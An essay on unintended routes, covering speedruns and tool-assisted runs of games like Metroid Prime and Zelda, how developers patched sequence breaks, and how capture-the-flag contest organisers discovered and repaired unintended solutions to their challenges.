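A record can stand for a long time because nobody is trying very hard to beat it, even when much faster runs are possible. In the four years to early October 2024, Wind Waker's runners improved the GameCube record only once, by 49 seconds. Then they broke it 11 times in two months, cutting it from 52:19 to 44:19. GamesRadar+'s *After a tough eight-year battle, a series of new glitches completely changed* credits two discoveries that made existing skips quicker and more reliable, along with a new strategy for one dungeon. One discovery involved the Game Boy Advance, a handheld console that players can plug into the GameCube to use an item in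 the game. Unplugging it twice lets them use the item in the final dungeon, where it should not work.

Prizes and equipment also affect records. On 30 September 2025 a woodworking company offered $5,000 and a Mario-themed table to whoever held the Super Mario Bros. record on 1 January. The record had fallen twice in the previous two years, and it fell three times in the next three months. The prize may not be the only cause, since from October the rules let runners switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. In June 2026 the Brazilian runner LeKukie took the record after other players donated better equipment.

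Most games attract no prizes and few runners, so a record that never moves is weak evidence that the design is sound.

Record times also fall both because players find new routes and because they get better at old ones. The fixed waiting times in Super Mario Bros. happen to separate the two fairly well. In most games, a run that is two minutes faster might contain a new skip, cleaner play or both, so the number of broken records doesn't show how often designers failed to foresee a route.

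### Tool-assisted runs as a stronger searcher

Tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) show what happens when a stronger searcher attacks an unchanged design. The maker of a TAS plays on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and can pause at every frame, save the machine's complete state, and return to any saved moment to try again. The maker can also read the console's memory, which contains exact positions and the values that determine seemingly random events.

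Save states make the biggest difference to the number of attempts a player needs. In 2016 the Super Mario Bros. record holder, darbian, estimated a success rate of about 3% on a fast version of the wrong warp and about 10% on another glitch. If the two are independent, a runner without save states would get both in about one run out of 333. With save states, the same player could retry each trick separately and would need about 33 tries at the first and 10 at the second, or 43 in all. Each extra trick multiplies the number of attempts needed without save states, but only adds to the number needed with them. Likewise, if a searcher can beat layers of protection one at a time, each extra layer only adds to the number of attempts.

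Makers use these advantages heavily. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, 2026) presents a tool-assisted run of the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2 that lasts under eight minutes. The run's makers went back to a saved state 70,432 times.

A stronger searcher's advantage depends on the game. It is now two frames in Super Mario Bros., but it has varied much more in the GameCube version of Wind Waker, whose record histories ZeldaSpeedRuns lists side by side.

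| Date | Best human time | Latest tool-assisted time | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 3:55:44 | 2:46:38 | Tools, by 29% |
| 15 July 2019 | 2:00:30 | 2:46:38 | Human, by 28% |
| January 2024 | 52:19 | 42:57 | Tools, by 18% |
| December 2024 | 44:19 | 42:57 | Tools, by 3% |

The second row compares a new human run with a three-year-old tool-assisted run, so it doesn't measure the limits of tools. It does show how much time a better route can save. The tool-assisted run executed the 2016 route perfectly but took 46 minutes longer than a person's imperfect run of a route that runners had discovered that month.

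Tool users also find tricks that people later learn to perform unaided. In June 2010 a Wind Waker player skipped the boss Puppet Ganon with a turbo controller, which presses a button faster than a thumb can. A runner first did it on a console without a turbo controller in January 2015. In Super Mario Bros., HappyLee, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, worked out a faster wrong warp in 2018 that players thought too difficult for a human. Niftski used a version of it in the September 2023 record. A designer who judged these tricks harmless because no human could perform them would have been proved wrong after about five years.

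### Automated search and AI

Runners have long used ordinary programs to look for tricks. A well-known glitch in Super Mario Bros. skips the animation of the flag coming down at the end of a level, but for years only tool-assisted runs used it. In 2016 a player called sockfolder wrote a program that tried Mario's possible movements by brute force and found a method that people could repeat. In April 2024, Wind Waker players used an improved script to find an easier, faster way to enter one of the game's temples early. They found many similar tricks around the same time.

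People still supply many of the starting points. In *Submission #9882*, eien86 (2025) describes a tool-assisted run of the first Metroid game that takes 7:52.69. A human speedrunner had published a way through a door that reached one boss 293 frames, or nearly five seconds, sooner than the existing tool-assisted run did. One of the run's makers then asked eien86 to rework the climb that follows, using an automated search program called JaffarPlus. The new ending of the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2 began with an accident in March 2025, when a player crashed the 38-year-old game in the final level and posted the result online. The crash gained the player nothing in that attempt, but HappyLee recounts that another player confirmed it could be used to run instructions of the player's choosing.

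Clear cases of AI discovering a new speedrun route are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. The best-known AI record is in the racing game Trackmania, where a time of 23.79 seconds on the first track had stood for two years. The YouTuber Yosh trained an AI on the track by reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a better score. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* says the AI matched the developers' target time after more than 3,000 attempts. After 400 hours it was consistently within hundredths of a second of the record, which it eventually beat. The gain seems to have come from more precise driving rather than a new shortcut.

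General-purpose AI models have been much slower than human speedrunners. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which is no longer the company's strongest model, took 160,021 frames to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, about four times the human record of roughly 40,435.

Playing the game may be the wrong test, though, because a model can search a program's code instead. In July 2026 the network programmer Glenn Fiedler warned game developers to fix security bugs because AI can now find them (Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*). Finding a security bug in an online game differs from finding a speedrun route, but the skills overlap. Players have already reconstructed the code of several old Nintendo games, so a model could look for glitches there without learning to play them.

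## Game revisions before and after sequence breaks were found

Speedrun records show what players do with a fixed design. When a publisher revises a game, many of the same players return to it with some obstacles changed, so comparing editions shows whether closing a route stops them from breaking the intended sequence. The comparison is a messy natural experiment, because publishers change many things at once and players can choose which edition to play.

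The best-documented case is Metroid Prime, which Retro Studios made for Nintendo's GameCube. The player controls Samus Aran, a bounty hunter exploring the planet Tallon IV. Samus needs specific items to get through some places, such as the Grapple Beam to swing across gaps and the Spider Ball to climb magnetic tracks. The designers relied on these requirements to control the order in which players see the planet.

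### Six builds in under five months

Players of Metroid Prime coined the term "sequence breaking" in a thread on the message board GameFAQs. The game's designers intended players to beat a rock monster called Thardus before they could get the Gravity Suit and the Ice Beam. On 18 January 2003, Steven Banks got both items without fighting it and announced this in the thread, which was called "Gravity Suit and Ice Beam before Thardus".

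The search had begun soon after the game's release. Samus can roll up into a ball and lay bombs, which throw the ball into the air. A player called akiraZ showed that carefully timed bombs could throw it higher than anyone expected, but few people cared, according to Metroid2002. Then Banks worked out a sequence of six bombs that nearly doubled the height of the usual bomb jump, and climbed a Spider Ball track without the Spider Ball. A "discovery frenzy" followed, according to the site.

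Retro built six GameCube versions of *Metroid Prime* within five months. The build dates come from The Cutting Room Floor's *Metroid Prime/Version Differences*, a list compiled by people who study how games change between releases.

| Build date | Edition | Main changes to unintended routes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2002 | North America, first | |
| 5 November 2002 | North America, second | Invisible wall above a gate |
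| 19 December 2002 | Korea | Not documented |
| 4 February 2003 | Europe and Australia | Root and "scan dash" removed, debris in front of two items |
| 11 February 2003 | Japan | As in Europe, and a stalagmite removed |
| 10 March 2003 | North America, Player's Choice | Root and scan dash removed, locks on the doors to two items |

Only the second build clearly shows foresight. Retro made it a week after the first, before the game went on sale in mid-November. The invisible wall is above the Runic Gate in the Arboretum, where players of the first edition can clear the gate with a bomb jump. Somebody had evidently noticed this before any customer could try it. But the developers fixed only that gate and did not change bomb jumps, which players went on to use all over the planet. The developers may have known about some of the other places and decided not to fix them.

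The same build has a change that The Cutting Room Floor can't explain. If the player enters a room called Ore Processing from the main quarry, a guard on the top floor now notices. Players aren't supposed to be able to enter that way until the guards have gone. Perhaps a tester had got in early, and the developers chose to make the room work properly for players who did the same.

It is hard to tell whether the changes in the 2003 editions show foresight or repair. Retro built the European edition 17 days after Banks's post. That edition also has new boss attacks, a narrator and rewritten story text, so most of the work must have started before the post, but a developer can remove a root in very little time. The Player's Choice edition, a reissue built seven weeks after the post, looks more like a response. According to The Cutting Room Floor, it fixes most of the bugs behind the popular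 sequence breaks.

In Andrew Mills's *Interview with LeRoy Strauss* (2005), a fan site asked Strauss about the attitude inside Retro. Strauss did not know for sure whether Retro or Nintendo had wanted the changes, and guessed "a bit of both". Strauss was flattered that people had played the game in such depth and thought those players should become testers for Nintendo.

### How runners got round the changes

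Runners kept notes on which tricks worked in which edition. The fullest are in *Metroid Prime/Skipping Items* on the SDA Knowledge Base, a wiki for speedrunners. Metroid2002's *PAL Differences* covers the European edition.

| What the developers changed | What runners did instead |
|---|---|
| Removed a root in the Ruined Shrine | Made a harder jump from a ledge |
| Removed a stalagmite in the Geothermal Core | Dashed through the air off an enemy |
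| Fixed a bug that let players slide up a track in the Furnace | Jumped off the wall beside it |
| Ran electricity through the middle of Research Access | Jumped out over the chasm and back in line with the gaps |
| Removed the scan dash | Dashed off enemies, or used bomb jumps |
| Put debris in front of the Plasma Beam and Grapple Beam | Collected Power Bombs early and blew it up |
| Locked the Plasma Beam's door until the player has the Grapple Beam | Nothing |

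The first four changes removed particular paths, and runners found a replacement for each one, usually a harder path. The designers had removed the places where players were standing, but a room with that much scenery has many others. The invisible wall in the Arboretum seems to have worked better, at least against players who stay inside the level. It covers the whole opening above the gate, so players have no neighbouring ledge to use.

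In the Geothermal Core, the European and Japanese editions also have smoother walls. Players of the first edition could land on a metal structure that runs round the room, and climb from there to the Plasma Beam without the Spider Ball. In the later editions, they fall into the lava if they aim for the old spot under the door, and have to jump much further along to a thin line of metal. But in trying to stop these players, the developers accidentally made the next step, getting on to a block of the Spider Ball track, much easier.

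### Removing a movement trick

The scan dash should have been a better target for revision than a root, because runners used it in many rooms. It is a kind of dash jump. Normally, when the player locks on to a target and presses jump while moving sideways, Samus makes a short dash. If the player releases the lock just after pressing jump, she flies sideways at high speed, much further than any ordinary jump would take her, according to SDA Knowledge Base's *Metroid Prime/Techniques*.

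In the first edition, the target can be an enemy or anything the player can examine with the Scan Visor, including plants and pieces of equipment, so many rooms without enemies have something to dash from. The later editions don't allow a dash from these objects. They still allow a dash from an enemy because the developers left the underlying trick in place.

The dash from the spaceship to the Space Jump Boots shows how much difference this made. In the first edition, players lock on to a glowing vine. In the revised editions, they go into the next room, lock on to a creature called a Seedling, and walk backwards through the door and onto the ship. The lock holds even after the door closes, as long as the door doesn't hide the creature.

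Runners then found a faster replacement that uses a beetle in another room. Metroid2002's *Speed Tricks* calls it "horribly difficult" and says its writer had managed it only six or seven times. Casual players can use the Seedling, so the route stayed open to everyone, though the developers had made it slower for most people and more difficult for runners.

The scan dash disappeared from two other rooms, with much the same result. In Twin Fires Tunnel, runners use a bomb jump instead. In Metroid Quarantine A, they lead a hostile Metroid to the top of the room, freeze it just before it grabs them, and dash off it. Most players had already found this easier than the scan dash, because the object they had to scan is at a bad angle.

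### Locks on the items

Putting conditions on getting an item had mixed results. The debris in the European and Japanese editions covers the doors to the Plasma Beam and the Grapple Beam, and only a Power Bomb clears it. The main Power Bomb upgrade is deep in the Phazon Mines, but Power Bomb expansions, which are meant to let Samus carry more bombs, work without it. Metroid2002 recommends an expansion that players can pick up any time after getting the Ice Beam.

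The debris therefore tests whether a player has a Power Bomb, although the designers probably cared whether the player had been through the mines. They avoided this mistake in a room called Elite Research, where a boss waits in a tank made of the same material as the debris. Wikitroid's *Elite Research* notes that Power Bombs won't break the tank until the player has the main upgrade.

The Sunchamber, where players fight the boss Flaahgra, has another condition that tests the wrong thing. The game resets the room and makes an artifact available once players have beaten Flaahgra, fallen from a ledge at the top of the neighbouring tower, and come back up. Climbing back is supposed to take the Spider Ball and Super Missiles, but runners drop off the ledge, land on an enemy that carries them up a little way, and use bombs to float back to the top. The game then resets the room as if they had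 made the intended climb.

The Player's Choice edition has stricter locks. The door to the Plasma Beam stays shut until the player has the Grapple Beam, and according to the SDA Knowledge Base, players can't get the Plasma Beam first in this edition. Nothing else in the table stopped runners so completely.

Even this lock isn't quite a goal check, because it tests a condition at the door, while the beam goes to anyone who touches it. The lock works only if the door is the only way in. Runners have long known how to get outside the walls of Metroid Prime through what they call secret worlds. A runner on Speed Demos Archive, who dislikes the name, describes a secret world as "a hole in the game's scenic collision detection".

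Moving around outside the level is awkward because the game can fully load only two rooms at once and freezes if the player tries to load a third. Runners have to load and unload rooms themselves by shooting doors and jumping on and off them. But locks inside the level may not matter to a runner who can do this. *Wallcrawling The Future of SW's/Wallcrawling* sketches a route into the Ruined Courtyard that relies on its doors being locked on only one side.

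Retro also fixed one sequence break only partially. In the first edition, players could take the Missile Launcher without starting the boss fight that guards it. The Player's Choice edition made the area that triggers the fight much larger, but a player who comes from behind can still avoid it. Checking whether the fight had happened when the player picks up the launcher would have covered every direction.

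### Trilogy and the remaster

In 2009, Nintendo released Metroid Prime Trilogy, which put Metroid Prime and its two sequels on one Wii disc. Retropixel's *Game versions* reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the Wii version of Metroid Prime kept the European changes, including the debris in front of both beams. The Wii version has its own speedrun record, so runners had a reason to look for sequence breaks in it.

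Players of the Wii version needed a very different route. In the beginners' route guide *Metroid Prime Wii*, Draconif warns that players have to leave the level to get the Ice Beam and again to reach the mines early. On this route, players collect a Power Bomb expansion first, then the Grapple Beam and the Plasma Beam, and get the main Power Bomb upgrade much later, so the debris had not restored the intended order.

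Draconif's route also enters a room called Waste Disposal early. Metroid2002 had listed the lock on that room's door as one of the changes in the European edition that did stop a skip. The door opens once the player has the Grapple Beam, according to Metroid2002, or the Power Bomb, according to The Cutting Room Floor. The route goes through it before collecting the main upgrade for either. Unless Nintendo dropped the lock from Trilogy, runners eventually got past the lock too.

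Players could still get the Space Jump Boots early. Shinesparkers' *Amazing Speedruns You Need to Witness* describes how Trilogy runners balance on an uneven rock and use a bomb jump to gain just enough height. The record holder in early 2025, MrMiguel, instead got the boots as soon as Samus left the ship, using a trick that players had thought only a tool-assisted run could perform. Later in the same run, MrMiguel made the game register Samus in the wrong room and trapped her in ball form so that she spun faster and faster. Her position could then jump almost anywhere for a single frame, which locked doors cannot prevent, and MrMiguel picked up two important items at once.

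Revisions sometimes work much better. A runner of the original Metroid Prime 3, which Trilogy also contains, wrote on Speed Demos Archive that almost none of the tricks in the run worked in Trilogy. This concerns one run, and later players may have found other tricks, but it shows that a publisher can remove most of a game's known routes in a single revision.

The evidence is too thin to rank the three kinds of change with any confidence. In the first game, a lock and an invisible wall worked best and removing objects worked badly, which fits the idea that a condition near the prize is stronger than an obstacle on one path. But the comparison rests on a handful of changes, and the strongest lock is in the edition that runners had least reason to play. Metroid2002's *Version Differences* recommends the first North American edition because no known trick fails in it.

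The 2023 Switch edition, Metroid Prime Remastered, adds little evidence. The Cutting Room Floor hasn't documented its changes, and the best-known story about an old bug returning in it is probably false. In the first edition, if a player beat the boss in Elite Research but left without picking up its reward, the Artifact of Warrior, the artifact disappeared. The player then could never finish the game, which requires every artifact. GoNintendo's *Metroid Prime Remastered reintroduces a game-breaking bug from the original release* announced that the remaster had revived this bug. A reader replied that the player who first reported its return had since admitted mixing up the rooms. TV Tropes still attributes the bug to the remaster's launch version, but Wikitroid lists the remaster among the editions where the artifact remains.

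### Patching Tears of the Kingdom

In 2003, Retro could change a game only on discs it had not yet made, whereas Nintendo can now patch games that people already own. Early speedrunners of The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom, released in May 2023, used a glitch to duplicate healing and combat items. They needed these items because they rushed to the hardest part of the game while the hero, Link, was still weak. Nintendo removed the glitch on 25 May with version 1.1.2.

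In June, Axios' *The race to speed through the newest Zelda hits some obstacles* reported that runners had soon found another way to duplicate powerful weapons. The record on the patched game was then 67 minutes 47 seconds, while runners on the older version were finishing in less than an hour.

The gap of at least 7 minutes 47 seconds understates the patch's effect, because every run begins with more than half an hour of challenges on an island in the sky. If those take 30 minutes in both versions, the rest of the run went from under 30 minutes to almost 38. These times are from a new game's first weeks, when records were falling quickly, so some of the difference may come from how much practice people had on each version. Both records have very likely been beaten since.

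Patching slowed runners down but did not end the search for duplication glitches. It also could not remove the old glitch for everyone, because players can choose not to install the patch. A designer who runs the game on their own servers can change it for every player at once.

### Leaving routes open

Designers can also accept that players will find other routes and make sure the game still works when they do. Before releasing Metroid Dread in 2021, Nintendo told players that they might be able to get items "earlier than the intended timing" and encouraged them to look for alternate routes. GamesRadar's *Nintendo teases Metroid Dread sequence breaks* raises the question of whether a sequence break still counts as one if the designer has approved it.

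Metroid Dread has a hidden reward for players who get the bombs early. Players normally meet the boss Kraid before they have bombs, but those who find them first can use them to finish Kraid off quickly. The developers must have planned this, because players who follow the intended order have no use for it.

Metroid Prime may contain an earlier example. Runners who take the Plasma Beam out of order can use it against Thardus, and it is the best weapon they could have for that fight. The SDA Knowledge Base suggests that the designers deliberately made Thardus weak to a weapon no player should have at that point. They may not have planned this, however. Thardus lives in a frozen region and the Plasma Beam is a heat weapon, so a general rule about heat and cold could produce the same result.

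Nintendo did not tolerate every trick players found in Dread. Players found that if they rolled into a zone patrolled by the game's hunting robots and changed back from a ball at the right moment in the doorway, nothing could hurt Samus, so they could run through enemies and cross burning or freezing areas without the proper suit. The effect ended when they went through another of the zone's doors or moved to a new area, but it helped them skip parts of the main route.

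Nintendo removed the glitch in November 2021. Unusually, it explained why, saying that players might trigger the glitch by accident and then have a very different experience from the one it intended. Automaton's *Metroid Dread invincibility glitch patched* (2021) interpreted the explanation as a courtesy to speedrunners, and added that some players had got permanently stuck while using the glitch. By Nintendo's reasoning, a difficult sequence break is fairly safe to leave in, because only players who look for it will use it.

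Speedrun times for Dread kept falling after Nintendo patched out the glitch. The fastest any% run was 1:10:42 when the patch was released, and by early 2025 MrMiguel had finished a run in under an hour. The later run belongs to a category that allows almost any glitch, so the two times may not be directly comparable.

In The Legend of Zelda: Echoes of Wisdom (2024), the player can copy more than 100 objects and monsters, called echoes, and place the copies almost anywhere. Terada, one of the developers, explains in Nintendo's *Ask the Developer, The Legend of Zelda* that the team had assumed some uses would break the game. They considered restrictions such as allowing only 20 echoes in a dungeon, but dropped the idea because players would be frustrated if something that had worked in one place was forbidden in the next.

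Eiji Aonuma, who produces the Zelda series, had long believed that players enjoy a game more if it begins with restrictions and gradually lifts them. On this project, the team removed one restriction after another and found that most had been unnecessary. They wrote a document to keep everyone to the new approach, which they called "being mischievous". Under this approach, players should be able to place things wherever and whenever they like, and to solve a puzzle with objects that aren't there when they arrive. Solutions "so ingenious it almost feels like cheating" should be part of the fun.

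This took a lot of work because the developers had to consider, for example, what would happen if a player met a monster on a snowy mountain and copied it inside a volcano. They could not have planned a response to every combination of echo and place, so each echo had to behave consistently wherever it appeared. They no longer had to predict how players would solve each puzzle, but they had to make sure no solution wrecked the game.

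### Routes that do harm

One objection is that designers can leave a route open only if it does no harm. A silly puzzle solution in Echoes of Wisdom harms nobody. In a hacking contest, one team's shortcut can push other teams down the rankings, so organisers sometimes repair a challenge while teams are working on it. Nintendo's patches support the objection, since the company invited players to break Dread's sequence but removed the game's invincibility glitch.

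The objection is correct for routes that lead straight to the thing a designer has to protect, because tolerance works only for detours that end somewhere acceptable. If reaching the Plasma Beam early were a disaster, Retro could not have made the game safe by giving Thardus a weakness to it.

It applies more widely than the objection implies, though, because designers can sometimes remove the harm without blocking the route. Retro fixed the disappearing Artifact of Warrior in two ways. In the Player's Choice edition, the doors of the room stay locked until the player picks up the artifact. In the European edition, players can leave without it, and it is still there when they come back.

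Both fixes handle the ordinary case of a careless player. The tolerant European fix is more secure here because it doesn't depend on the designers knowing every exit. It still works when a player leaves by one they never thought of, such as a hole in the wall.

It does depend on knowing what can go wrong. The first edition's designers let players leave the room without noticing that this could make the game impossible to finish. Still, designers can probably list the few things that would ruin a game, such as players losing an item they need to finish it, more easily than all the ways those things could happen.

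When designers assume players will follow the intended order, a sequence break can leave the game in a bad state. Metroid Fusion, released the same year as Metroid Prime, has a strictly linear story, and TV Tropes describes a sequence break after which a boss the player still has to fight is missing. Super Metroid is eight years older but handles players who reach places early much better.

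## Reports from organisers of hacking contests

An unplanned route through a hacking challenge would be stronger evidence of the limits of foresight than a similar mistake in a video game, because the challenge's designer knows that every player will attack it. The makers of Metroid Prime could expect most customers to play the game more or less as they had built it, and stopping attackers was not anyone's main job.

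The comparison is a little unfair to the challenge designers, who have to leave one way in on purpose and who work quickly. *pico-Boo!*, by Owens, Fulton and colleagues, reports that picoCTF 2018, a contest for school students run by Carnegie Mellon University, had 108 challenges. Two people made most of them, and the whole set took about eight months. Designers may have missed some routes only because nobody had time to look for them.

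### From idea to scoreboard

A challenge author starts with a technical idea, such as a mistake in how a website handles passwords, and builds a small program around it. rCTF's *Challenge design*, part of a guide for organisers who use the rCTF contest software, lists what goes with the program: a description, the flag, any files for players to download, connection details if the program runs on the organisers' server, and preferably a working solution for testers. Authors often give players the source code with the secrets removed.

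The organisers put the program in a container, a package that holds everything it needs to run, so that players attack the same version that the testers tried. The server may start a separate copy for each team or let everyone connect to one. Many challenges require players to take control of the program, so the container must keep those who succeed out of the rest of the server. rCTF advises organisers to treat every container "as already compromised", even when the intended solution gives players no such control. It also advises them to block an internal address where cloud servers can get temporary passwords.

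In many contests, a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it. The hardest challenges at WeCTF 2022 were worth 3,000 points with no solves, 2,815 with two and 1,610 with 21, according to the list WeCTF published afterwards. An easy unintended solution can therefore reduce the scores of teams that solved the challenge by a harder method.

### Where unintended solutions come from

Some unintended solutions come from a second bug in the challenge author's own code. One author admitted on CTFtime that the previous year's version of a Python password checker "had way too many solutions", because it ran whatever players typed as code. In reverse-engineering challenges, players study a program to find the input it accepts. *Suggestions for running a CTF*, a guide that anyone in the CTF community can contribute to, says that by far the most common way to break such a challenge is to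 write a program that accepts more than one input.

Other unintended solutions come from mistakes in packaging and hosting. An author may put the wrong file in the download, so KAIST, a South Korean university, gives students a template with one folder for players and another for the source code and solution. Organisers can also configure the server badly. The organisers of the first pCTF ran challenges on a machine that did not support NX, a protection that stops a computer from running data as code. They found out only after the contest, because they had not tested it thoroughly.

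Players can also guess the flag. If it is the name of a city, they can submit thousands of cities. rCTF's *Challenges*, a list of recurring mistakes, warns that players can try every possibility if there are no more than about 17 million. It also warns about programs that check a flag one character at a time and stop at the first wrong one. Such a program runs very slightly longer when the first character is right, so a player who times it can find that character, then the next. A flag of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10^28 possible values, but this player needs at most 520 guesses, because they keep each correct letter as a tool-assisted speedrunner keeps progress with save states.

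Finally, a challenge author writes a few lines of code on top of a lot of software that other people wrote. In at least two well-known contests, players solved challenges through this underlying software.

### Google's chatbot

LOG4J, a challenge in Google's 2022 contest, is a chatbot on a web page. A Java program on the server answers each message and holds the flag in its settings. It records the player's commands with Log4j, a popular logging library. The previous December, Log4j had become notorious for a flaw that let attackers take over servers. Google used a later version without that flaw, but Log4j still replaces certain expressions in a log entry with values from the server, so a player can make it write the flag into the log. The difficulty is that the web page shows only the program's ordinary output, not the log.

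*GoogleCTF2022-Log4j* (2022), a solver's account in Chinese, describes a way round this. The solver made Log4j look up a resource whose name was the flag. No such resource existed, so Log4j issued a warning that quoted the name. Whoever designed the challenge seems to have assumed that anything sent to the log would stay there, but Log4j's own warning appeared in the ordinary output.

The contest also had a second version, LOG4J2, which replaces suspicious output with a notice that it has censored sensitive information. The solver calls the first solution unintended and guesses that Google made LOG4J2 in response, but Google may have planned the sequel from the start. The second flag contains the words "and-you-thought-it-was-over-didnt-you", which fit either explanation.

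In either case, the filter was a weak obstacle. The chatbot has a command that repeats the player's text, and *log4j2* describes how a solver used it to find out which words the filter blocked. They were "ERROR", "WARNING", "Exception" and "CTF", and every flag began with "CTF".

Forty-three teams solved LOG4J2, even though the filter kept the flag off the page. Players could work out the flag without seeing it by writing expressions that caused an error only if the flag began with certain characters. A correct guess produced the censorship notice and a wrong one produced an ordinary reply, so players learned from each reply whether their guess was right. Seven such tests are enough to identify one of the 95 characters on a keyboard. The solver who wrote in Chinese got the same information from timing, using expressions that took the server far longer to process when a guess was right, and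 thought this was the intended solution.

### A flaw in the web server

The hacking team hxp ran its own contest in 2021. One challenge, "includer's revenge", is a single line of PHP, a programming language for websites. It either displays a file on the server or runs it as a program, and the player chooses which file. The player has to get something useful onto the server to run. In the solution hxp describes, the player uses the display option to make the server write a file whose contents the player controls, and then runs that file.

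Three teams, pasten, Super Guesser and p4, showed that a more general method worked. PHP websites often run behind Nginx, a program that handles visitors' requests and stores some of the data in temporary files. A player can put code in one of these files and get PHP to run it. The method doesn't need the display option, so it also worked on another of the contest's challenges, "counter". hxp's *The end of PHP LFI challenges (?)* credits the teams with showing that players could use the flaw over the network, but thanks them for "also discovering" it, so the organisers may have known about it beforehand.

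The organisers had a much easier solution to "counter" in mind, but hxp reported that all teams seemed to have used the Nginx method. The organisers had misjudged which route players would find first, and ended up publishing the easy solution themselves. A team with a method that works on a whole class of challenges has little reason to look for a weakness specific to one of them.

After the contest, a player found another way into "includer's revenge". In *Solving "includer's revenge" from hxp ctf 2021 without controlling any files*, loknop notes that the organisers had changed the PHP installation to stop previously known solutions. These changes blocked particular routes, so they could only stop the methods the organisers knew about. The organisers had complete control over their one line of code, but PHP and Nginx offered more ways to run a program than they had anticipated.

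### One variant in a hundred

picoCTF's organisers gave different teams different versions of the same challenge. For the 2014 contest, which had 3,185 eligible teams, they wrote ten challenges as templates and had a computer generate 100 variants of each. Burket, Chapman and colleagues described the results in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2015).

In a challenge called ZOR, students had to decrypt a message. The generator picked a key from 0 to 255 for each variant and used it to flip some of the bits in each character. One variant got key 0, which flips no bits, so anyone who received it could read the flag without decrypting anything. That variant had more than twice as many right submissions as wrong ones, while in the others wrong submissions outnumbered right ones by about ten to one. In total, 554 teams solved ZOR, though only about one team in 100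 got the unencrypted message.

The organisers had assumed that every key would encrypt the message, but key 0 leaves it unchanged. A single variant has a 1 in 256 chance of drawing key 0, but the chance that at least one of 100 variants draws it is 1 − (255/256)^100, or about 32%. Leaving 0 out of the list of keys would have prevented this. The same contest had a Caesar cipher challenge whose generator chose how far to shift each letter from all 26 possible values. One of those also leaves the message unchanged, although the paper reports no trouble with it.

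### Revenge releases

When an unintended solution makes a challenge too easy, organisers may release a repaired version as a separate challenge, often with "revenge" in its name. *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends leaving the original up where possible and being "extremely sensitive" about changing anything a team has already solved.

A revenge release can give away the flaw it fixes. If players can download the source code of both versions, they can use a standard tool to list the lines that differ. Organisers usually change only what they must to close the unintended route, so the list shows where the flaw was. A team that had solved neither version can then use the shortcut in the original, if it is still open, and can guess that the intended route lies in the unchanged code. According to rCTF, this devalues the work of the teams that found the original solution. It recommends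 encrypting the new source code with the original challenge's flag as the password, so that only teams that solved the original can compare the two.

Encryption hides a program's code but not its behaviour when it runs. The LOG4J2 players worked out what the filter blocked just by sending it words.

The repair may also leave another unintended solution in place. The Code Blue challenge that hxp solved in an unintended way was called "something revenge", so it was presumably a repaired version. The solution relied on a short loop that stopped checking the input at the first wrong character.

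The drop in solves after a revenge release could be a very poor estimate of how many teams used the shortcut, as three pairs of challenges at WeCTF 2022 show. Each pair had an easier and a harder version, and WeCTF did not present any of the harder ones as a repair.

| Easier challenge | Change in the harder version | Solved easier version | Solved harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a dinosaur to the corner of a map | Nearly every move kills the dinosaur | 159 | 9 |
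| Make a web tool reveal a file | The file has a random name | 21 | 4 |
| Extract the flag from a packaged program | The program hides the flag better | 8 | 3 |

The number of solves fell by between 63% and 94%. The web tool is the closest to a typical repair, because the program and its flaw stayed the same. In the easier version, players needed only one line of text to make the server send a file called "flag". In the harder one, they first had to discover the file's name. If this had been a revenge release, it would have looked as if 17 of the 21 teams had used a shortcut, when in fact the challenge had become harder. Some teams may not have tried the second version.

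(The intended way to keep the dinosaur alive is another kind of save state. The server sends the player a signed record of the dinosaur's position after each move, and a player whose dinosaur dies can send back an earlier record and carry on from there.)

### What organisers recommend

The most common advice is to have somebody else try the challenge. *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends that someone other than the author write the solution, and rCTF recommends ideally having two testers per challenge. Venax (2025) advises new authors on picoCTF's website to look for unintended solutions during testing. Venax warns that an author may plan ten steps and then see someone get the flag with a ten-line script.

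There is some evidence that outside testers help. *What I've Learned Writing CTF Challenges* (Genovese, 2017) describes a DEF CON contest challenge made up of 334 programs generated by a script. A colleague who tested it found a bug in about 30 seconds.

Testing can also miss a bug that affects only some variants. In picoCTF's Internet Inspection challenge, the code that tidied up submissions also removed a final "t" or "d", so it rejected the correct flag in about one variant in 13. The organisers had solved several variants before the contest without noticing, and fixed the bug about 30 minutes after the start. If they had tested five variants, they would have had a 67% chance, (12/13)^5, of missing it. They would have needed to test 38 for a 95% chance of finding it. For the same chance of finding ZOR's single bad variant, they would have needed to test 95 of the 100. A script that solved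 all 100 variants could have caught the Internet Inspection bug, but it might have solved the unencrypted ZOR message without reporting an error unless it had been written to check that messages were encrypted.

rCTF also recommends one core idea per challenge. Its reason is that players who get stuck on a two-part challenge can't tell whether they are on the right track in either part. A simpler challenge should also have fewer interactions for the author to overlook, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has fewer unintended solutions.

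If everyone attacks the same running program, one player can alter it, crash it or leave a hidden way in. Organisers can prevent this by giving each connection or team a separate copy. *corCTF 2022 Challenges* (2022) reports that corCTF's organisers dropped a finished challenge before that year's contest because players could have made it unsolvable for everybody else. Separate copies still contain any flaw in the original, and they don't protect the rest of the organisers' equipment. corCTF had trouble that year with a previously unknown flaw in its "admin bot", a program that opens links sent by players.

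Organisers also recommend freezing challenges early. The bug that Genovese's colleague found took 30 minutes to fix, and Genovese estimated that fixing it a week earlier would have taken five. A rushed repair is also risky. When another of Genovese's challenges failed during the 2015 contest, the same colleague insisted on waiting 15 minutes after the repair before anyone declared it fixed.

Generated variants do more to catch copying than to prevent the author's mistakes. Copying another team's flag is an unintended route, and an ordinary scoreboard can't detect it because every team has the same flag. If each team has its own flag, the scoreboard can check that a flag belongs to the team submitting it, which is a better test of whether that team solved the challenge. Picking from 100 variants works almost as well, because any two teams will rarely get the same one.

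Of 127,412 submissions to the ten generated challenges in 2014, 1,081 (0.8%) were correct for another team's variant. These came from 460 teams, 14% of the total. Burket and colleagues grouped repeated attempts by the same team into 530 cases, and in 68% of these the team later solved the challenge. The organisers could also tell when a flag had leaked. After a player posted solutions on YouTube, many more teams submitted the flag from the video for the wrong variant.

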